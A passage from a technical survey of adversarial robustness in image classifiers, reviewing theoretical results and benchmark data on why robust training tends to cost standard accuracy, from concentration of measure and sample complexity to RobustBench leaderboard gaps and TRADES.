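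Barati and colleagues also ran experiments on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They trained one classifier on ordinary digits, another on adversarial versions of digits, and a third on both. The first was right on 89.0% of ordinary digits and the second on 90.0% of adversarial ones. The third was right on 88.6% of ordinary digits and 88.0% of adversarial ones, slightly worse than the specialist in each case. In a separate test with ordinary neural networks, a pair of specialists again beat a single network by a statistically significant margin.

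Barati and colleagues interpret this loss as a cost of continuity, but it is more likely to come from the networks or their training, because a continuous solution must exist for the original training images. The closest MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so r is half that distance, 0.37, and the distance-based classifier is robust on them at a budget of 0.3. The classifiers were also weak compared with the small networks that Yang and colleagues trained, which got over 99% of ordinary digits right. On CIFAR-10, the method reached only 25% accuracy, and Barati and colleagues drew no conclusion. They accept that the question of continuity "remains open".

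### Concentration of measure

Another argument for unavoidable conflict relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a hemisphere and the points within a distance of 0.1 of it cover about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, they cover all but about one part in 70 million. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines this effect, concentration of measure, as the property that most of the probability lies close to every large enough set.

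Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply it to classifiers. In n dimensions, the part of the sphere within ε of a hemisphere is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

with distance measured along the surface. Any other set that covers at least half the sphere expands by at least as much, whatever its shape. Now take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. The rest of the sphere covers at least half, so nearly every point is within ε of an input that the classifier puts in another class. If two classes each fill half of the 3,072-dimensional sphere evenly, then at a budget of 0.1 the formula guarantees that at most one example in about 3.7 million from such a class is both correctly classified and safe. As *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) reports,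 Mahloujifar and colleagues proved similar results for evenly spread points on spheres, balls and cubes.

These results depend on the classes being spread out. Images whose colour values run from 0 to 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a version for this case. Consider again a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the space. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of its examples that the classifier gets wrong, or that the adversary can make it get wrong, is at least

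1 − U · [1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)]

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the cube. (The paper's simplified version contains exp(−2πε²), which should be exp(−πε²).) If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, U is 2, and at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, at least 79% of the examples are misclassified or vulnerable. If U is above about 9.5, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. A class has a U of at least 16 if just four of its colour values always lie in the lower half of their range, and real image classes are far more restricted than that.

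The bound is even weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. With U = 2 and a budget of 8/255, it guarantees only that at least 6% of examples are wrong or vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues say the weakness is not a failure of their method, and a simple example confirms this. If the two classes differ in whether one colour value is above or below 0.5, classifying by that value is always right, and only the 6% of examples near the dividing line are vulnerable.

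The bound therefore does not contradict the result for separated classes. If two classes on a high-dimensional sphere are well separated, the same geometry forces at least one of them into a tiny part of the surface. Its density there is then so high that the bound no longer constrains anything. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks whether real data have enough structure to escape the worst case.

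Shafahi and colleagues show that high dimensionality alone does not make a task vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. If each block is b pixels wide, every ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of b, and so does the smallest perturbation that defeats every classifier, so the enlarged task is no harder than the original. They then compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Classifiers were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10's classes being more varied and less concentrated. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the adversary's budget and the norm.

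### Small errors in high dimensions

Concentration of measure can also make a classifier vulnerable when the classes are separate, if the classifier makes any errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A rule that compares an input's distance from the centre with 1.15, the midpoint between the radii, is perfectly accurate, and no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than 0.15 can change its output.

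A neural network trained on 50 million points from the two spheres made no errors on 20 million more. A deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of only 0.18 from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search was confined to the sphere, so these errors were on valid members of the class.

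The explanation is a theorem that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million raises the limit only to about 0.23. If there are no errors, there is no limit.

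Gilmer and colleagues showed that training can reach this perfect solution. They used a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, and with 50 million training examples it learned one that fits entirely between the spheres. With only a million, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than 300 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that works on this task. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 connects the inner points with each other and leaves the outer ones isolated.

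Accuracy and robustness do not conflict on the spheres, since a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. This relationship may not hold for real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of only 1.3. So a classifier on MNIST could in principle become far more robust without making fewer errors.

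### When the classes overlap

Some tasks have no gap between the classes. A photograph taken at dusk might be labelled either "night" or "day", so no classifier can be perfect, even without an adversary. Morris and colleagues study how much the best robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier in such cases. They consider two classes and allow any decision boundary, which corresponds to a model of unlimited flexibility.

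Let ρ₀(x) and ρ₁(x) be the densities of the two classes at x, weighted by how common each class is. The Bayes classifier chooses class 1 wherever ρ₁ is larger, so its boundary lies where the two are equal. Morris and colleagues compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier using the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to class 1. This is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. They call closeness in this sense geometric accuracy, which describes how far the boundary has moved, not how many examples the classifier gets wrong.

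They prove that within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and

Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth,

where C depends on the densities, the norm, the number of dimensions and the part of the space, but not on ε.

To see where the two rates come from, suppose the robust classifier's region for class 1 extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. We can reassign a ball within the excess to class 0. Per unit volume, the benefit is at least proportional to D, because class 0 becomes more common further from the Bayes boundary. The harm per unit volume is proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius, because the adversary can succeed near the ball's new boundary. The robust classifier is already optimal, so the benefit cannot exceed the harm, and D is at most of order ε/radius. Next to a smooth boundary, there is room for a ball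 of fixed radius, so D is of order ε. Near a corner, the radius may have to shrink with D, in which case D² is of order ε and D is of order √ε. Morris and colleagues give a calculation for a sharp corner which suggests that the √ε rate cannot be improved. The robust classifier rounds off the corner because this shortens the boundary that the adversary can exploit.

The loss of standard accuracy can be much smaller than the shift in the boundary. The two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so changing the answer there adds little error. If the boundary is smooth, the robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier only in a strip whose width is of order ε, where the difference between the densities is also of order ε. The extra standard error within a bounded region is therefore of order ε².

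For example, suppose a single feature is normally distributed in each class, with means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first class is four times as common as the second. The Bayes classifier has a threshold of 0.347 and a standard accuracy of 98.26%. With a budget of 0.5, the best robust threshold is 0.462, which lowers standard accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. With a budget of 0.25, the threshold moves less than half as far, and standard accuracy falls by 0.01 points.

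The theorem is consistent with the earlier impossibility results. Kumano's theorem shows that the loss can be positive for every budget above zero, while this one limits how far the boundary can move as the budget shrinks. The conflict found by Tsipras and colleagues holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one for linear classifiers and suggest that flexible ones avoid it. Their theorem does not cover this conflict, because it requires continuous densities and the reliable feature in Tsipras and colleagues' example takes only two values.

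The other assumptions are also restrictive. At every point of the space, at least one class must have a positive density, which excludes any gap between the classes. The theorem therefore cannot apply to the r-separated classes of Yang and colleagues. It may not apply to photographs either, because most combinations of colour values look like noise and belong to no class. The theorem also assumes that, near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

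The bound also depends on the constant C, which typically grows with the number of dimensions d, and grows in proportion to d when the boundary is smooth. The new exponents do not depend on d, unlike the exponent in an earlier result by Morris and Murray, which limited the distance to order ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, this power of ε is 0.999 at the usual budget of 8/255, so the earlier result gives almost no information. The new theorem shows how the distance shrinks with the budget, but it gives no useful estimate of the distance for that budget and number of dimensions.

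Morris and colleagues also extend the theorem to classifiers that minimise robust error on a finite sample. Here they assume that both classes have a density above some positive minimum throughout a bounded region, so that every input could belong to either class. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, their proof needs slightly more than

ε^(−2d)

examples, apart from constants and logarithms. If the boundary has corners, the exponent is −1.5d, but the guarantee is only of order √ε. With a budget of 0.1 and a smooth boundary, this means about 10,000 examples in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, the number has more than 9,000 digits, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. Morris and colleagues expect that about ε^(−d) examples should be enough, roughly one for every ball of radius ε, but even that number has more than 4,600 digits. These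 are the requirements of a method that assumes almost nothing about the data, and a method that exploits the structure of images could need far fewer.

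## If a robust and accurate classifier exists, why does training miss it?

A training algorithm works from a finite sample, chooses among the functions that one network can represent, and stops after a limited amount of computation. For each of these limits, theorists have found tasks where it prevents the algorithm from finding a robust classifier that exists. Most of the central results date from 2018 to 2021, and papers from 2025 and 2026 have strengthened some and narrowed others.

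### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two equally common classes with d features, normally distributed around the means +θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 in size, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). In this model, a single labelled example is enough to learn a rule with a standard error of at most 1%. To reach a robust error of 1% against an ℓ∞ budget ε of up to 1/4, a rule of the same kind needs about

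ε²√d

examples, unless the budget is so small that one example is still enough. No learning algorithm of any kind can do noticeably better than guessing with fewer than about

ε²√d / log d

examples. For a fixed budget, the gap between standard and robust learning therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

For example, let d be 10,000, every mean be +1 or −1, and σ be 6. The learner multiplies its one example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear rule. Each weight is the true mean plus noise six times as large, but the evidence from 10,000 features adds up, and standard accuracy is about 99.7%. An adversary that can change each feature by up to 0.25 pushes every feature against its weight. The damage is proportional to the total size of the weights, which is mostly noise, so robust accuracy is only about 28%. If the learner averages ten examples,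 the noise in each weight falls to 1.9, and both accuracies exceed 99.9%.

The lower bound holds for every algorithm because, after a few examples, the best estimate of each feature's mean is close to zero. If all these estimates are smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract them from a new input, and the result gives the learner no information about the class. (The log d appears because even the largest of the d estimates must be smaller than ε.) The attack resembles the one in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, but here a robust and accurate classifier exists, and the learner can find it with enough data.

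The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear rules again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to +1 or −1 first removes the perturbation, and one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%.

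Two recent papers show that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, in the worst case over all distributions. They measure the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, V, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules without a constant term, V equals the number of features. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that if some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, about V/α examples are enough for a robust error of α, whatever perturbations the adversary uses. The earlier upper bound could be exponential in V.

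These results are compatible with the Gaussian model. Ordinary learning is unusually easy in that model because it needs one example, while learning a linear rule can take about d examples in the worst case. Robust learning needs about √d examples, which is also below the worst case.

The new guarantees also require a different learner. Adversarial training looks for the single classifier with the lowest robust error on the sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some classes with V = 1, every learner that outputs a single member of the class can fail. The 2026 algorithms instead train many robust classifiers on random subsamples and take a majority vote. This helps because a single classifier may be right on almost all perturbations of a new input, but the adversary needs only one on which it fails. Different classifiers tend to fail on different perturbations, so the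 vote corrects these errors. Montasser proves that the number of classifiers must sometimes be exponential in V, however many examples are available, although for linear rules a number proportional to V is enough.

### How correct extra data can raise standard error

Adversarial training adds altered examples with correct labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that such examples can still raise standard error, even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

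A version of their regression example has three features and the true rule y = x₁ + x₃. Adding (1, 1, −1) to an input leaves y unchanged, so a robust predictor should ignore that perturbation. The learner has one training example, the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many linear rules fit it, and the learner chooses the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum:

y = x₃

Robust training adds the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give

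y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃

The weight on x₁ has improved, but the rule now uses x₂, which is irrelevant. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, x₁ has variance 1, and x₂ has variance 10. The first rule ignores x₁, so its mean squared error is 1. The second rule's error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. If both variances were 1, the extra example would have halved the error.

The harm arises because the learner minimises the size of its weights, while its error also depends on how much each feature varies. With enough different examples, only the true rule fits and the conflict disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trend on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced standard accuracy by less as the training set grew. They suggest that the loss might vanish with unlimited data, but they are extrapolating from at most 50,000 images. Tsipras and colleagues had found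 the opposite trend.

In a second example, the true function is a staircase, and most inputs lie on a few of its steps. A learner biased toward smooth curves fits a handful of points with a straight line, which is roughly right everywhere. If it must also fit small perturbations of those points, it has to reproduce the flat steps around them, and the resulting smooth curve is far off elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already used a staircase to show that this loss of accuracy shrinks as the sample grows.

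### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset, but a classifier can learn to keep its predictions stable around an input without the input's label. Robust self-training therefore trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses that classifier to label a larger unlabelled set, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets.

In the regression example, the unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies much more than x₁. Among the rules that fit the labelled example and ignore the perturbation, self-training picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary rule. This rule weights x₁ by 10/11 and x₂ by 1/11, and its error is 0.09, below both earlier figures. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method's standard error is never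 higher than the ordinary rule's. The method's robust error equals its standard error.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the few labels that are enough for ordinary learning are also enough for robust learning if the learner has on the order of ε²√d unlabelled inputs. This reduces the number of labels needed for robust learning, but not the total number of inputs. In the example with 10,000 features, the rule learned from one labelled example gives the right label about 99.7% of the time, so averaging over inputs it has labelled works nearly as well as averaging over correctly labelled ones. Even a first classifier that is wrong a third of the time is good enough, because the errors shrink the average without changing its direction much.

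Experiments on photographs support the claim that labels are not what training mainly lacks. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images without their labels and raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given.

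Unlabelled images can improve standard accuracy as well. When Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 of them to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. But ordinary self-training on the same images reached a standard accuracy of 96.4%, almost five points higher.

### When more data hurts

More data helps only if the robust rule it leads to is also accurate. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study this with normally distributed classes and a linear loss, which measures how strongly the classifier favours the right answer rather than how often it is right. They prove that against a weak adversary, more data always lowers the standard loss. Against a medium one, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data is added. Against a strong one, more data eventually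 raises the loss.

With a single feature, the weak and strong regimes are easy to derive. Let the feature have mean μ in the positive class and −μ in the other, and let m be the learner's estimate of μ from n examples. Robust training chooses the weight w, between −W and W, that maximises

w·m − ε|w|

The learner gives the feature full weight, with the sign of m, if |m| is larger than ε, and zero weight otherwise. If ε is below μ, more data makes it more likely that m exceeds ε and the learner uses the feature correctly. If ε is above μ, the adversary can cancel the feature, and more data makes it more likely that |m| is below ε and the learner ignores the feature. Standard performance then falls, because the feature is still predictive on unaltered inputs.

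The same calculation contradicts the claimed medium regime. Whenever ε is below μ, more data makes the right weight more likely and the wrong one less likely, so the standard loss can only fall. For μ = 1, a noise level of 2 and ε = 0.9, the learner averages 35% of the best possible score with one example, 56% with ten, 69% with 100 and 94% with 1,000.

In Min and colleagues' second model, performance is measured by counting errors. Each column has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a threshold in each column, which stays at zero unless the training data favour another value. A threshold of zero classifies both points correctly. But if the budget exceeds 2μ, the learner must lower the threshold below −μ to protect a positive training point, which misclassifies the negative point in that column. Every newly sampled column adds an error, until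 standard accuracy falls to 50%. Here the conflict is already present in the distribution and the budget, and a larger sample brings the learner closer to a robust optimum that is inaccurate.

### Whether robust classifiers must be more complex

Nakkiran gives a task in which simple classifiers face a trade-off and more complex ones don't. Each feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51, and the ℓ∞ budget is ½. A rule that adds up k features is wrong at least when all k are wrong, which has probability 0.49^k, so a very low standard error requires a large k. The sum has an average of only 0.02k in the right direction, however, and the adversary can shift it by k/2, so the chance that the rule survives an attack falls exponentially with k. For linear rules whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

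robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. For a budget of ½, the steps of the proof allow γ = 0.16. A standard error of 1% then implies a robust error of at least 52%, and a standard error of 0.01% implies at least 77%. Rounding each feature before adding them up removes the conflict, as in the second model of Schmidt and colleagues.

Rounding adds little complexity, so Nakkiran also constructs a task in which a robust classifier must be exponentially more complex than an ordinary one. The input contains a string of bits z and one extra feature that reveals the label g(z), where g is a function that no fast algorithm can compute much better than by guessing. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra feature, but an adversary can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute g. Nakkiran concludes that robustness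 may conflict with simplicity rather than with accuracy. The constructions prove that this can happen, but the ordinary-sized networks that Yang and colleagues fitted to test images suggest that it doesn't happen for photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate robustness to the number of parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples with d features more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, so that it has partly memorised the noise. They prove that, under certain conditions, its Lipschitz constant L (the steepest rate at which its output changes) is at least of order

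√(nd/p)

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but to fit them smoothly, with L bounded by a constant, it needs about n·d.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. On data with this property, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². The bound is close to the best possible, because a model can store all the examples in n(d + 1) parameters and place a smooth bump at each one. That model fits the training data smoothly, but its predictions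 are uninformative for inputs far from the training examples.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so Bubeck and Sellke take the effective dimension to be between 15 and 150. Under the law, a model would then need about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. Bubeck and Sellke describe the comparison as "highly speculative". The law concerns ℓ2 distances and the fit to training data, while the experiments used ℓ∞ distances and measured robust accuracy on test images.

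"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicts that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40 for that dimension, which multiplied by 14 million images gives only 0.6 billion parameters.

The law does not apply if the labels have no noise, or if training stops before the model fits the noise, so it does not show that every robust classifier must be large. Later work has changed its scope:

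- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption of isoperimetry. For arbitrary bounded data, the guaranteed bound is then only about √(n/p), without the factor d.
- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves the original conjecture for two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor. The 2021 theorem had required weights of limited size.
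- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extends the law to data with heavier tails, but the full bound requires that p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. A model with n·d parameters usually exceeds that limit. The bound that remains calls for only about n√d parameters, and for some distributions and very large models, Peter shows that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

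Making a network larger also doesn't always make it robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which one simplified type of network, a random-features model, stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

### When finding the classifier takes too much computation

Even with enough data and a large enough model, finding a robust classifier may be computationally intractable. Bubeck and colleagues show that data are often not the main obstacle. If every task in a family has a robust classifier, a learner can test all the candidates on a sample, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The family in Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound has about 2^d members, so about d examples are enough. But testing every candidate may take exponential time.

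They then construct a task on which no learner of a broad type can avoid such a search. An efficient algorithm can learn a simple linear rule that is accurate but not robust. A classifier robust to large ℓ2 perturbations also exists, but it depends on a few directions hidden at random in a high-dimensional space. Along those directions the two classes are well separated, yet many of their averages, such as the mean and variance, match those of ordinary Gaussian noise. The theorem covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only by querying averages over the data and include standard gradient-based training. These algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn robustly even for small perturbations, even when each answer is extremely precise.

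The theorem does not cover methods that do not work through averages, such as copying the label of the nearest example. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), constructs a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The task has a robust classifier that tolerates perturbations comparable in size to the inputs.

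These tasks are artificial, and robustness adds little computation in some more regular cases. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) considers linear rules on log-concave data, a family that includes normal distributions. Its algorithm finds a classifier with few inputs near its decision boundary and a standard error close to that of the best linear rule. It runs in time of about d^(1/α²), where d is the input dimension and α is the allowed excess error, which matches the fastest known algorithm that ignores robustness. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) studies the broader class of all functions with few inputs near the boundary, and notes that learning this class can take exponentially many examples without assumptions about the data.

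### The gap between training and test accuracy

Yang and colleagues found that, on real images, robust methods work well in training but much less well on new images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Its standard accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 6 points for ordinary training.

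*Does Order Matter* (2026) connects this gap to the law of robustness. It proves that a smooth model that fits its training data below the noise level has higher robust error on new data than on the training set. Noise in the new labels limits how low the model's error on new data can go, while its smoothness keeps its robust error on the training set low.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to discourage memorisation. One method they tested, TRADES, penalises any change in the network's output within the budget. Each cell of the table gives the result without dropout, then with it. The last column is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, in percentage points.

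| Dataset and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% → 93.1% | 54.2% → 57.9% | 25.7 → 6.5 |
| SVHN, TRADES (strong penalty) | 91.8% → 93.5% | 58.1% → 63.2% | 23.9 → 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 49.9 → 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (strong penalty) | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 42.7 → 26.5 |

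On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of the most accurate robust network from 92.4% to 95.2%, which is 1.5 points below an ordinary network with dropout. That robust network was trained on a combination of ordinary and adversarial losses. Since dropout uses the same images, part of the original drop in accuracy on SVHN must have come from the training method. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network was still more than 7 points behind the ordinary one. All the robust accuracies are upper bounds, because they were measured with a ten-step attack and a stronger attack could lower them.

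Another flaw in adversarial training may be that it perturbs images near the decision boundary too strongly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images near the boundary as those that an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget could still defeat. When they reduced the perturbations of only these images to a tenth of the budget, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Reducing the perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust.

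## How much accuracy do robust image classifiers lose in practice?

By July 2026, the average robust classifier for CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget was 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one. Bunzel calculated this from the 98 models for that budget on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. The table shows the averages for all four of its tracks (186 models in total), with gaps in percentage points.

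| Track and budget | Models | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
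| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

### Which ordinary classifier to compare with

The measured loss can halve depending on which ordinary classifier a robust one is compared with. On ImageNet, the best ordinary classifier scores 91.0% and the median one 82.6%. The best one also differs from a typical robust model in design, size and training data, so the accuracy gap between them reflects those differences as well as robustness.

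Comparing networks of the same architecture still understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the networks were trained differently. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used extra data, and ordinary networks might beat their published scores if they were trained on the same data. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the ordinary networks' scores from their original training recipes, even where improved recipes exist.

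For 94 models, Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network of the same architecture and used a related network instead. Bunzel usually compared WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, with WideResNet-40-8, which has 40 layers and half the width. On CIFAR-100, this comparison mistakenly uses WideResNet-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a standard accuracy of 75.1% and a reported gap of 20.2 points, which implies a reference score of 95.3%, but an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore too large. The 14.0-point gap for exact matches is more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

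Bunzel reports two robust models that are more accurate than their matched references, by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track and 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 reference must be a substitute for an exact match, because every robust model with an exact match on that track scores at least 0.84 points below its reference. An ordinary network the same size as the robust model would probably score higher than the substitute. The most robust ℓ2 model also beats its substitute, by 0.17 points, so there are at least three such cases. The ImageNet model has an exact match, but a better training recipe could easily raise the reference's accuracy by more than 0.39 points.

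### The trend and the current leaders

Between 2020 and 2024, the average standard accuracy of each year's new robust models rose from 84.6% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet. The gap to the best ordinary classifier of the time fell from 14.9 to 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0 to 13.7 points on ImageNet, partly because the best ordinary accuracy stopped improving, at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and 91.0% on ImageNet in 2022. In 2018, when the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 93.6%, the gap was only 6.4 points.

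In July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. The top models on all four tracks used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a trained robust network to suppress small variations in its internal features.

| Track | Leader's standard accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
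| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On every track, the ten most robust models are more accurate on unaltered images than the average robust model. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, their mean standard accuracy is 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for the whole track. Better data and larger networks can improve both standard and robust accuracy, so the two often rise together across models.

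Even a gap that has lasted for years is evidence only about the methods tried by researchers, who have mostly competed on robust accuracy. A better combination of standard and robust accuracy may still be possible.

### Moving along the frontier with TRADES

The trade-off is easiest to see when researchers keep the network and data fixed and change only the emphasis on robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to allow this. It starts from the identity

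robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for the adversary to change the answer. In the night and day example, the threshold at 0.50 has no natural error and 20% boundary error, while the threshold at 0.60 has 10% natural error and no boundary error.

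TRADES trains a network f to minimise the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where the maximum is over every x′ within ε of x. The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs, and the second penalises any change in the output that the adversary can cause. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10:

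| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

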